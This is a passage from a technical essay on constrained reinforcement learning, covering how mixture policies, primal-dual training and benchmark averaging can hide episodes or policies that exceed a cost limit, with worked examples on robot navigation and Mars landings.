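| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 100 | 27 |

The stochastic policy exceeds the limit more than twice as often as the mixture, but usually by only a few units. The mixture is safer if a cost of 21 is as harmful as any higher cost, but the stochastic policy is much safer if the harm grows with the cost or only becomes serious around 35.

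The law of total variance explains the difference in spread. If $C$ is the cost of an episode and $I$ is the component that the policy draws beforehand, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid I)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid I]\big).$$

The variance of an episode's cost is the average variance within a component plus the variance between the components' expected costs. Each component of the mixture has a fixed cost, so only the second term remains. It equals $0.2\times0.8\times100^2=1{,}600$, for a standard deviation of 40. The stochastic policy has one component, so it has only the first term. Each of its 100 independent steps contributes $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, for a total of 16 and a standard deviation of 4.

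The difference widens in longer episodes, because the variance between components grows with the square of the number of steps, while the variance from independent steps grows only linearly. With 10,000 steps and a limit of 2,000, the mixture's standard deviation is 4,000 and the stochastic policy's is 40.

In a process that never ends, this difference determines whether a policy meets a stricter kind of limit. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require the average cost over time to stay within the limit with probability one, not just in expectation. With new draws at every step, the average settles at 0.2 per step in practically every run, so the policy meets a limit of 0.2. With a single draw, one run in five has an average of 1 per step, so the policy fails to meet that limit. Ross and Varadarajan find that the two kinds of limit are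 equivalent for some classes of problems, but that for many others the feasible and optimal policies differ.

Drawing again at each step reduces the spread between episodes only if each draw has little effect on later steps. As the linear program showed, the best policy under a single limit may randomize in just one state. If every episode passes through that state once, as at a fork between two routes, choosing at random there has the same effect as choosing at random before the episode starts.

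New draws can even increase the spread. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) describes a process with a single state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. A policy that counts its steps can continue 19 times and then stop, so every episode lasts 20 steps. A policy without memory that continues with probability 19/20 has the same occupancy measure, but its episodes vary in length. If every step costs 1 and the limit is 20, the counting policy always costs exactly 20. The memoryless policy costs more than 20 in 36% of episodes and more than 60 in about 5%.

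Converting a mixture into a single stochastic policy, as in Section 1, preserves the expected totals but can change how costs vary between episodes, as Laroche and colleagues' example shows. An engineer who has measured how often the mixture exceeds its limit must therefore measure this again after the conversion.

### Planning a path and landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues computed the best mixture for two larger problems, each with a limit on the probability of failure. In one, a vehicle crosses a 100-by-100 grid while random noise pushes it off course, and failure means hitting an obstacle. In the other, a spacecraft lands on Mars, and failure means coming down on dangerous terrain.

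| Problem | Component | Weight | Failure probability | Expected distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, limit 2% | Longer path | 17.0% | 0.64% | 130.8 |
| Grid, limit 2% | Shorter path | 83.0% | 2.28% | 98.7 |
| Mars, limit 0.1% | Safer site | 84.9% | 0.016% | 645.49 |
| Mars, limit 0.1% | Riskier site | 15.1% | 0.574% | 641.02 |

On the grid, five trips in six under the mixture follow a policy whose risk is only 14% above the limit. In return, the mixture's expected path is 104.2 units long, compared with 130.8 under the best deterministic policy. An operator who can justify a risk of 2% can probably also justify 2.28%, and might do better to raise the limit slightly and always take the shorter path.

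The landing problem uses the real terrain of the East Margaritifer site, at a resolution of one meter. The lander can correct its course in three stages, each with some error. The distance in the table is how far a rover must drive after landing to reach two scientific targets. Here the mixture exceeds the limit less often, but by much more. About one landing in seven has a failure probability 5.7 times the limit, and these landings account for 86% of all expected failures.

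The mixture also reduces the expected driving distance by only 0.1% compared with the safer site, to 644.8, while raising the average failure probability from 0.016% to 0.1%. At the critical multiplier, where the two sites tie, losing a lander counts as much as about 800 units of driving, only a quarter more than the drive the agency sent the rover to make. Hardly anyone would value a Mars mission so low. The optimizer selects the mixture because the objective doesn't reward keeping risk below the limit, so any reduction in driving justifies raising risk up to that limit.

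### Whether the draw counts as risk

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a landing site at random may sound unrealistic, and they offer two ways to read the result. Suppose an agency has 1,000 landers and needs 999 of them to land safely. The best plan then sends 849 to the safer site and 151 to the riskier one, with an expected loss of

$$849\times0.00016+151\times0.00574\approx1.$$

This plan needs no random draw, because the probabilities have become shares of the fleet. The average is the right target for an agency that cares only about the total, but actual losses can still differ from it. If the landers fail independently, the agency has just over a one-in-four chance of losing two or more.

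For a single lander, the probability of failure depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows the outcome of the draw before the landing, the probability is either 0.016% or 0.574%, and the higher figure exceeds the limit. If the observer does not know the outcome, the probability is 0.1%. Ono and colleagues compare the second observer to someone outside the box that holds Schrödinger's cat.

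Economists who study random decisions draw a similar distinction. *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) reports a general consensus that a decision maker should not benefit from a random draw if she sees its outcome before she decides. In some theories, she can benefit if she commits beforehand to acting on the outcome.

One of their examples shows why commitment matters. A manager must choose one of five projects and wants to minimize a risk measure that decreases with expected value and increases with shortfalls below it. The best single project scores −0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% lowers the score to −0.69. But project 4 alone scores 1.13, the second worst of the five. If the draw selects project 4, a manager who is free to reconsider will switch to another project, which removes the benefit of the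 draw.

An agency with one lander has the same difficulty. If it draws the riskier site and then checks that site against the 0.1% limit, it will reject the site. If it redraws until a site passes, it will always land at the safer one. The agency can obtain the mixture's small gain only if it is willing to carry out a landing that it would reject when considered alone.

Similar disputes arise over chance in the environment. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Haviv in which a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, in expectation. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the policy does. Otherwise the policy has a choice, and the action with the higher reward leads to 10% of the time in bad states. This action would bring the average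 to 15%, so the limit rules it out. Yet when the policy chooses, the process can no longer enter the worse region, and 10% on its own would meet the limit.

A limit on an average can also be too lenient after an unlikely event. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the probability of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the best policy after a win is to squander all the money, because winning is so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average.

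The same arithmetic applies to a mixture policy. If a component has weight $w$ and the rest of the mixture has an expected cost of $c_{\text{rest}}$, the mixture meets the limit $d$ as long as the component's own expected cost is at most

$$\frac{d-(1-w)\,c_{\text{rest}}}{w}.$$

In the landing problem, with the safer site as the rest of the mixture, a component with a weight of 15.1% can have a loss probability of up to about 0.57% and the mixture will still meet the limit of 0.1%. The maximum rises to 8.4% for a weight of 1% and to 84% for a weight of 0.1%. So the mixture could include a policy that loses more than five landers out of six, provided the agency draws that policy only once in a thousand landings.

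Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to what the decision maker controls. In Haviv's example, they would not impose the limit on the region that the policy cannot avoid. The same principle supports applying the limit to each component of a mixture, because the operator chose all the components and can remove any of them.

One objection is that knowing the outcome of a draw does not change how often landers fail. If an agency makes independent draws for many landings, the long-run failure rate is 0.1% regardless of who knows the outcomes. This is a good argument for an insurer, or for a regulator concerned with the total number of accidents, but it does not help someone who depends on one particular lander or works in one particular warehouse. In software, the outcome is also seldom hidden for long, because the system has to load the component before running it.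 An operator who could look up the component and stop the run has little excuse for not knowing its risk.

### One draw per episode, per vehicle or per fleet

In the warehouse, the spread of outcomes depended on how often the operator drew a policy. In a fleet, several vehicles can also share one draw. Suppose each of 100 vehicles makes 1,000 trips. Each trip fails with a probability of 0.016% under one component and 0.574% under the other, with weights of 84.9% and 15.1% as before. The expected number of failures is about 100, however the operator organizes the draws.

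| When the operator draws | Standard deviation of total failures | Probability of more than 200 failures | Expected failures of one vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before every trip | 10 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| Once for each vehicle | 22 | under 0.1% | 0.16 or 5.74 |
| Once for the whole fleet | 200 | 15% | 0.16 or 5.74 |

The spread grows because trips that share a draw tend to fail together. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the components' failure probabilities and $w$ for the weight of one of them. For two trips that share a draw, the covariance between their failures is

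$$w(1-w)(p_2-p_1)^2,$$

and for two trips with separate draws it is zero, if they are otherwise independent. The covariance is only about 0.000004 here, but it applies to every pair of trips that shares a draw. There are no such pairs if the operator draws before every trip, about 50 million if it draws once for each vehicle, and about 5 billion if it draws once for the fleet.

Drawing a policy before every trip gives all vehicles the same risk, and each vehicle's record gradually approaches the average. The average guarantee is most informative in this case.

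If the operator draws once for each vehicle, the total remains fairly predictable, but about 15 vehicles run permanently at 5.7 times the limit. People who regularly work near one of these vehicles bear a risk that doesn't show in the fleet's statistics. The operator can identify such vehicles from their records, but only after they have failed. Withdrawing every vehicle after its second failure would remove 98% of the risky ones within their 1,000 trips, and only about 1% of the others.

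With one draw for the whole fleet, the total number of failures will be far from the expected 100. It will be about 16 if the draw goes well and about 574 if it goes badly. Good results on some vehicles can't offset bad results on others, because all the vehicles have the same weakness. This happens when a company picks one policy at random from those produced by a training run and installs it on every vehicle. It can also happen by accident, for instance if all the vehicles start their random number generators from the same seed and therefore pick the same components.

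The draw must also be independent of the circumstances in which the component will operate. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, met this requirement in a system that decides when a medical AI has enough information to diagnose a patient. For each patient, the system draws one of at most three stopping rules and follows it to the end. The draw is independent between patients and never depends on a patient's characteristics or test results. If the most lenient rule went mainly to the patients who were hardest to diagnose, the error rate could be much higher than the weighted average of the rules' error rates.

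### What to measure

Anyone who has to approve a mixture should therefore ask for each component's expected cost and weight, not only the weighted average. They should also ask how often episodes exceed the limit, by how much, and what the worst episodes cost, because expected costs alone give little information about this. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality shows only that at most one episode in $k$ can cost $k$ times the average or more.

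Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested policies trained by five standard algorithms to steer simulated robots past hazards. They measured the mean cost over all episodes and over the worst tenth. The limit on expected cost was 25. On the PointGoal1 task, policies trained by CPO, one of the five algorithms, had a mean cost of 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst tenth. The other algorithms exceeded the limit even on average. Across three navigation tasks, the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

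In another comparison, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had a mean cost of 20 on the task PointPush1, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so those episodes accounted for practically all the cost. The rest had almost none, so anyone who watched only a few runs would probably have thought the robot safe.

Tetteh and Fleming turned off the policies' random choice of actions for these tests and gave each episode a new layout of hazards. Episodes of the same policy therefore differed because of the environment, and removing the policy's own randomness was not enough to make these robots safe. Stricter training did not help either. On PointGoal1, they tried four kinds of stronger constraints, and the robots stopped making progress on the task long before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit.

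They also judged safety separately for each training run. On a simulated walking task, their algorithm produced five policies, and they measured each policy's average cost over its worst tenth of episodes. The mean of these five values was 10.7, well within the limit, but one policy's value was 28.3, which exceeded it, so they did not count the algorithm as safe on that task. A company that installs one of these policies needs to know whether that particular policy meets the limit.

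The share of episodes above the limit can be misleading on its own. In the 100-step example, 20% of the mixture's episodes exceed the limit, against 44% of the stochastic policy's, which makes the mixture look safer. Reporting a second share, for episodes above the level where the harm becomes serious, corrects this impression. The number of test episodes also matters. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 per policy, so each figure for the worst tenth averages only ten episodes. If a mixture has a component with a weight of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 random episodes will not include it.

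### How many test episodes each component needs

For a small failure probability, the required number of tests is easy to calculate. A component that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.1%, the tester needs

$$0.999^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx2{,}995.$$

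A quick approximation is 3 divided by the risk, which gives 3,000 here. Because a good component can also fail by bad luck, a tester may prefer a longer test that allows a failure or two. The tester has to set the number of allowed failures before the test starts.

| Failures tolerated | Episodes needed | Chance of passing with a true risk of 0.016% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 62% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 82% |
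| 2 | about 6,290 | 92% |

Optimal mixtures do badly in such tests because they meet a binding limit exactly, with no margin. The landing mixture therefore has a failure probability of 0.1%, which gives it only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 episodes without failure. A designer who wants a mixture to pass has to aim well below the limit. Wu and Rus designed theirs for an error rate of at most 20% and tested it against a limit of 25%.

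Testing the mixture as a whole also leaves its rare components largely untested. Of 2,995 random draws from the landing mixture, only about 452 would select the riskier site. If none of the landings failed, the tester could conclude that the average risk is at most 0.1%, but only that the risk at the riskier site is at most about 0.66%. Collecting 2,995 landings at that site through random draws would take nearly 20,000 episodes. A tester who can choose the site directly needs 2,995 episodes for each site, or 5,990 in all.

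A test of the whole mixture must also make a separate, independent draw for each episode. Wu and Rus point out that their exact test would not be valid if one draw determined the stopping rule for all test patients, because the results would then all depend on that draw. In the landing problem, a tester who draws once and uses the result for every episode has an 85% chance of never testing the riskier site.

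If the tester requires every component to pass, testing each at 95% confidence is enough. A mixture with an unacceptable component can pass only if that component passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Wu and Rus use the same reasoning to test two requirements at once, a low error rate and a minimum share of patients the system diagnoses without referring them to a doctor.

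If the tester tests several candidates and approves any that pass, each unacceptable candidate adds another chance of a mistake. With ten candidates, a simple correction divides the permitted 5% by ten, which raises the requirement to about 5,300 episodes without failure for each candidate.

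## What primal-dual training guarantees, and for which policy

Ono and colleagues computed the two-component mixtures for the grid and the Mars landing from a known model. In reinforcement learning, a mixture is usually a by-product of training. The standard theorem about primal-dual training covers the mixture that picks at random from all the iterates of a run, of which there may be thousands. Engineers normally install the last iterate, which the theorem does not cover.

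### Two alternating updates

Training starts with a policy $\pi_1$ and a multiplier $\lambda_1$, often zero. With a single cost limit $d$, update number $k$ has three steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimate its expected cost $J_c(\pi_k)$. For every state $s$ and action $a$, also estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the expected total of $r-\lambda_k c$ from that point on if the policy takes $a$ first.
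2. Shift probability toward the actions with a high $Q_k$:
$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,Q_k(s,a)\big).$$
3. Raise the multiplier if the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and lower it if the cost is below the limit:
$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\Big\{\Lambda,\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big\}\Big\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far each update moves, and $\Lambda$ caps the multiplier. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyze these updates for an unknown environment, and Müller and colleagues call them the vanilla scheme.

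When a neural network represents the policy, gradient steps replace the formula in step 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a standard algorithm such as PPO needs only small code changes to handle constraints. The benchmark collections Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium made the resulting method, PPO-Lagrangian, a popular baseline.

A slower variant, dual descent, finds a best response, meaning a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, before each multiplier update. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) analyzes this variant and notes that training a policy to convergence for every multiplier may take too much computation, which is why many methods update the policy and the multiplier in parallel.

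### The step in the proof that introduces the average

An update rule has low regret if, over a whole run, it does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The policy updates try to raise $L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda(J_c(\pi)-d)$. Low regret for them means that for every fixed policy $\pi$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K L(\pi,\lambda_k)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)\le\varepsilon_K.$$

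The multiplier updates try to lower $L$, so for every fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K L(\pi_k,\lambda)\le\delta_K.$$

Both errors shrink as the run gets longer. If each policy is a best response to the current multiplier, then $\varepsilon_K\le0$, because it does at least as well at that multiplier as any fixed policy. With a suitable step size, a standard bound on gradient steps gives $\delta_K\le\Lambda G/\sqrt K$ for the multiplier, where $G$ is the largest possible difference between a policy's cost and the limit.

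Adding the two inequalities cancels the terms $L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)$. Now let $\pi$ be the best policy $\pi^*$ within the limit, for which $L(\pi^*,\lambda_k)\ge J_r(\pi^*)$. This leaves

$$J_r(\pi^*)-\bar J_r+\lambda\,(\bar J_c-d)\le\varepsilon_K+\delta_K,\qquad \bar J_r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K J_r(\pi_k),\quad \bar J_c=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K J_c(\pi_k).$$

From this line on, the bound applies only to the average of the iterates. The comparison multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every $k$, so the individual costs appear only in a sum, and no later step can separate them.

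Setting $\lambda=0$ shows that the average reward falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_K+\delta_K$. For the cost, set $\lambda=\Lambda$ and let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier. The inequality from the duality proof, $\bar J_r\le J_r(\pi^*)+\lambda^*(\bar J_c-d)$, then gives

$$\bar J_c-d\le\frac{\varepsilon_K+\delta_K}{\Lambda-\lambda^*}.$$

The cap must therefore exceed the optimal multiplier. Since $\bar J_c$ is the expected cost of the mixture policy that draws one of the $K$ iterates with equal probability, the theorem guarantees that this policy is nearly optimal and nearly meets the limit. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, state the result for a wider class of problems and credit it to Abernethy and Wang.

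A shorter argument covers the cost alone. As long as the multiplier stays below its cap, each update changes it by at least $\eta(J_c(\pi_k)-d)$. Summing over the run gives

$$\bar J_c-d\le\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta K}.$$

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the multiplier as a memory of how far past behavior has missed the requirement. It rises when an iterate exceeds the limit and falls when one stays below it. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average over iterates stays near the limit, even if individual iterates exceed it.

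### One state and two actions

Suppose there is only one state and one decision per episode. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is 0.3. If $p$ is the probability of the risky action, then

$$L=p-\lambda(p-0.3).$$

The best policy has $p=0.3$, which gives a reward of 0.3. The critical multiplier is 1. Below it, the best response is always risky, and above it, always safe. A risky update raises the multiplier by $0.7\eta$, and a safe one lowers it by $0.3\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, and a tie going to the safe action, dual descent settles into this cycle:

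| Update in the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Policy | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | risky |

Three iterates in ten always take the risky action, so over a full cycle the average cost and average reward are both 0.3, which is the highest reward the limit allows. But no single iterate is optimal, because seven in ten earn nothing and the other three have a cost of 1, more than three times the limit. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes.

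The average also approaches the limit slowly. If the multiplier starts at zero, the first 15 iterates are all risky. They put the total cost 10.5 above what the limit allows, and later cycles never offset this excess. The average cost is still 0.39 after 115 updates, and it takes about 1,050 updates to fall to 0.31. Leaving the first 15 iterates out of the mixture removes the problem.

The extremes arise because $L$ is linear in $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ unless the two tie. $L$ is also linear in the multiplier, so the exact best multiplier against a fixed policy is usually zero or the cap. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bang-bang" response and notes that rewarding the policy for randomness does not remove it.

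The gradual update in step 2 makes the policy move smoothly, but it doesn't settle either. In this example, very small steps keep the quantity

$$\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2-0.3\ln p-0.7\ln(1-p)$$

almost constant, so the policy and the multiplier circle around the solution. Each step of finite size increases this quantity a little, which pushes the circle outward until the multiplier reaches its floor of zero. In the resulting cycle, with small steps, the multiplier swings between 0 and 2, and the probability of the risky action between about 3% and 77%. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also observe persistent oscillation when they run a primal-dual method on a problem with one state and two actions.

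Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same switching in a problem with three regions. An agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two monitored regions and should otherwise be in the remaining region. The best policy acts on a fair coin toss at every step. Dual descent instead produced policies that either always stayed in a monitored region or always left it, and only the average over many runs met the requirement.

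A primal-dual method switched in the same way, but with a delay. In one cycle the multiplier passed its critical value about 8,000 runs before the policy changed, because the policy first had to relearn. Meanwhile the multiplier kept rising, so the violations were larger than under dual descent. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in general, if such training is stopped at a given update, the current policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

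### What an engineer can deploy afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies, and an engineer has to decide what to install. The guarantees below hold to within the training error in the theorem.

| Installed after training | Guarantee that survives | One-state example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new random iterate for each episode | The limit holds on average over many episodes | About 30% of episodes cost 1 |
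| One random iterate for good | The limit holds only in expectation over the single draw | 30% chance of a cost of 1 in every episode |
| The last iterate | None | A cost of 0 or 1, depending on when training stopped |
| The policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure | This policy's own expected cost meets the limit | Risky with probability 0.3 in each episode |

The operator has to keep every network from the run to draw a new iterate for each episode. Lu and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of mixture policies, along with the possibility that a single policy may violate the constraints significantly. The operator can reduce storage by measuring each iterate's expected reward and cost and choosing new weights with a small linear program. A problem with $m$ limits needs at most $m+1$ iterates, by the same counting argument as for occupancy measures. In the one-state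 example, one risky and one safe iterate are enough.

Permanently installing one randomly chosen iterate takes no more storage than installing the last one. The last iterate is worse in one respect, because which policy it is depends on the training schedule. Runs of 1,000 and 1,001 updates can end with policies at opposite extremes.

Of these options, only the policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure meets the limit as a single policy. It is computed by converting the mixture into a stochastic policy as in Section 1, with every iterate weighted equally. The conversion gives no probabilities in a state that no iterate visits, so Zahavy and colleagues choose all actions with equal probability there. The calculation is easy with a small, known model, but with a neural network there is no table of visits to average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say it is difficult to describe the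 average policy without storing the whole sequence. An engineer could run the mixture in a simulator and train a new network to imitate its actions, since the recorded states would occur in the right proportions. The imitation would be imperfect, so the engineer would have to measure its cost separately.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier during operation. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an additional input, so that it can give a best response at any value. After each period, the system adjusts the multiplier based on the measured cost. They prove that the long-run average cost of a single run then meets the limit with probability one, assuming that some policy stays strictly within every limit and that the measured costs are unbiased.

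This is stronger than a guarantee in expectation, but it does not cover the early part of the run. Their procedure starts with a multiplier of zero, so in the one-state example it would take the risky action throughout the first 15 periods. The procedure also requires a system that can observe its own costs while it operates.

Another option is to save many iterates, test them and install one that passes. The guarantee then comes from the test, not from the theorem. With dual descent in the one-state example, the only iterates that pass are always safe and earn nothing. The gradual update does better because its policy crosses $p=0.3$ twice in every cycle, so some saved iterate is probably close to the best policy. In problems with many states, an iterate that meets the limit may not be near the best policy. The test also has to correct for the number of iterates tested.

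### Why averaging action probabilities is different

In the one-state example, averaging the action probabilities of all iterates gives the best policy. In general this fails, as at the junction in Section 1, and the averaged policy can be dangerous even when every iterate is safe.

Consider two policies for a robot outside a room, where a dangerous action costs 1. Policy A enters the room and acts safely there. Policy B never enters, but would take the dangerous action if it were inside. Both have an expected cost of zero, and so does a mixture of the two. Averaging their action probabilities gives a rule that enters with probability 1/2 and, once inside, takes the dangerous action with probability 1/2. Its expected cost is

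$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1=0.25.$$

With a limit of 0.1, the averaged rule's cost is two and a half times the limit, although neither policy ever incurs any cost. The policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure avoids this problem. It enters the room half the time and always acts safely inside, because every visit to the room comes from policy A. Testing policy B would not reveal the danger, because B never reaches the state where it would act unsafely.

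Averaging the weights of neural networks has even less justification, because a network's action probabilities are not linear in its weights. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on a two-state problem in *ReLOAD*. The averaged iterates converged when the policy was a table, but averaged network weights did not.

A team of agents can also lose the guarantee if its members randomize separately. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The team earns 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.5. At the optimal multiplier, "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" are tied.

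If the agents share a fair coin toss to choose between these pairs, they earn 3.5 at a cost of exactly 0.5. If each tosses its own coin, they differ half the time and earn only 2.75, less than if both always chose 1. Without a shared draw, they can earn at most about 3.09 within the limit. Separate draws only reduce the reward here, but they would be dangerous if differing choices incurred the cost, as with two cars that must agree on which goes first.

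### Weak regret, strong regret and error cancellation

Unsafe iterates also matter during training if the system learns in the real world. Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways to count violations over $K$ episodes, where the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Müller and colleagues call them weak and strong regret. For a single limit,

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+,$$

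where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With several limits, both definitions take the largest sum over the limits. Regret for the reward has the same two versions, with $J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)$ in place of $J_c(\pi_k)-d$. These terms can be negative too, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best policy within it.

Dividing the weak regret by $K$ gives $\bar J_c-d$, the quantity that the averaging proof bounds. In weak regret, errors from different policies can cancel. Suppose the policies in the one-state example alternate between $p=0$ and $p=0.6$. After every second episode, the weak regret is zero for both cost and reward. But every second policy has twice the permitted cost and adds 0.3 to the strong regret for the cost, which reaches 150 after 1,000 episodes.

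Müller and colleagues compare this to a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. In a simulator the crash does no harm, so the engineer only has to worry about the policy that training produces, but on a real road the cautious episode doesn't undo the crash.

Strong regret also matters for the choice of a policy after training. If the strong regret is $R$, at most $R/\varepsilon$ of the policies can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, so a random draw selects such a policy with probability at most

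$$\frac{R}{\varepsilon K}.$$

With a strong regret of 1,000 over a million episodes, a randomly drawn iterate has at most a 2% chance of exceeding the limit by 0.05 or more, but a weak regret of 1,000 does not imply this bound. Permanently deploying one randomly drawn iterate would therefore be much more defensible when the strong regret is this low.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of roughly $\sqrt K$ on strong regret for algorithms that solve a linear program before every episode. These algorithms choose a policy that meets the limit in an optimistic model of the environment, so violations come only from errors in the model, which shrink with more data. For dual and primal-dual methods, which need much less computation in large problems, they could prove bounds of this order only for weak regret. For the dual method, they believed that the difference was real and not a flaw in the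 analysis.

The one-state example supports them. After the initial phase, dual descent's weak regret stays bounded, but its strong regret keeps growing by 0.21 per update. Müller and colleagues later proved that a modified primal-dual method can make strong regret grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Oscillation in published runs

Müller and colleagues tested the vanilla scheme on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint because an easy constraint would not cause oscillation. The vanilla scheme kept breaking the limit throughout the run. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster but didn't change the size of the oscillations. It still had lower weak regret than the modified method, which settled down.

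Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same behavior in larger tasks with neural networks. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the policy alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it. Their own method found a kneeling walk that met the limit.

In another task, a paddle had to catch falling balls while spending little time on the left side of the screen. The standard method produced policies that either caught the balls but spent too long on the left, or ignored the balls that fell there. Switching between such policies gives a good average, but an engineer who deploys only one of them gets a policy that meets just one of the two requirements.

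These examples come from work that proposes a remedy, so the researchers had reason to choose problems where training oscillates. But other researchers also treat the instability as a normal part of the method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a broadly recognized challenge even with a single multiplier.

A common remedy is PID control, which adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess cost, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It depends heavily on tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports results for several values of the setting that governs the response to the rate of change. On CarPush, a simulated driving task, they were as follows:

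| Setting | Violation rate | Size of violations | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 19.2 | 35.3 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 24.9 | 46.8 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 12.8 | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 96.5 | 121.5 |

The settings 1 and 0.01 have almost the same average cost, but violations are rarer and larger with one than with the other. On a second task, CarButton, the violation rate was at least 99.8% at all three settings tested. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints, only a narrow range of PID settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits.

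### What benchmark results average over

Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds and plot the mean, which can completely hide oscillation in the individual runs. Moskovitz and colleagues show that individual runs of the walker swing widely, but their mean learning curve looks stable because the runs are at different points of their cycles.

The one-state example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose ten runs end at the ten different points of the cycle. A table would report the mean cost of their last iterates as 0.3, with a standard error of 0.15. It would look as if the method met the limit with some noise, yet three of the policies cost 1 and the other seven cost 0. This is error cancellation again, but between training runs instead of between updates.

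Extreme limits can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the thresholds commonly used for the Real-World RL Suite, a set of control tasks with constraints, were extreme values that Calian and colleagues had selected to avoid oscillation. With a limit of 0.01 in the one-state example, 99% of the iterates would be always safe, so the last iterate would nearly always meet the limit. Tests at such extremes reveal little about limits in the middle of the range, where the reward and the constraint really compete.

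Even papers that study the problem report their results differently. Moskovitz and colleagues compare methods by their scores at the end of training, averaged over eight seeds. Their score subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit but gives no credit for staying below it, so a cautious run can't cancel out an unsafe one. They also show individual runs. Müller and colleagues plot the cost of each successive policy, along with regrets averaged over five runs. Yu and colleagues report that mean cost is within budget in all six of their settings, but a mixture of safe and unsafe policies can also meet that criterion.

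Someone choosing a training method from such results should look for the cost of each seed's final policy, measured over many episodes with the policy fixed. The costs of the last few dozen iterates from the same run are just as useful. If they rise and fall around the limit, the final policy's cost depends on when training stopped, and the next run may not repeat a good final result.

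## Training one stochastic policy that meets the limit itself

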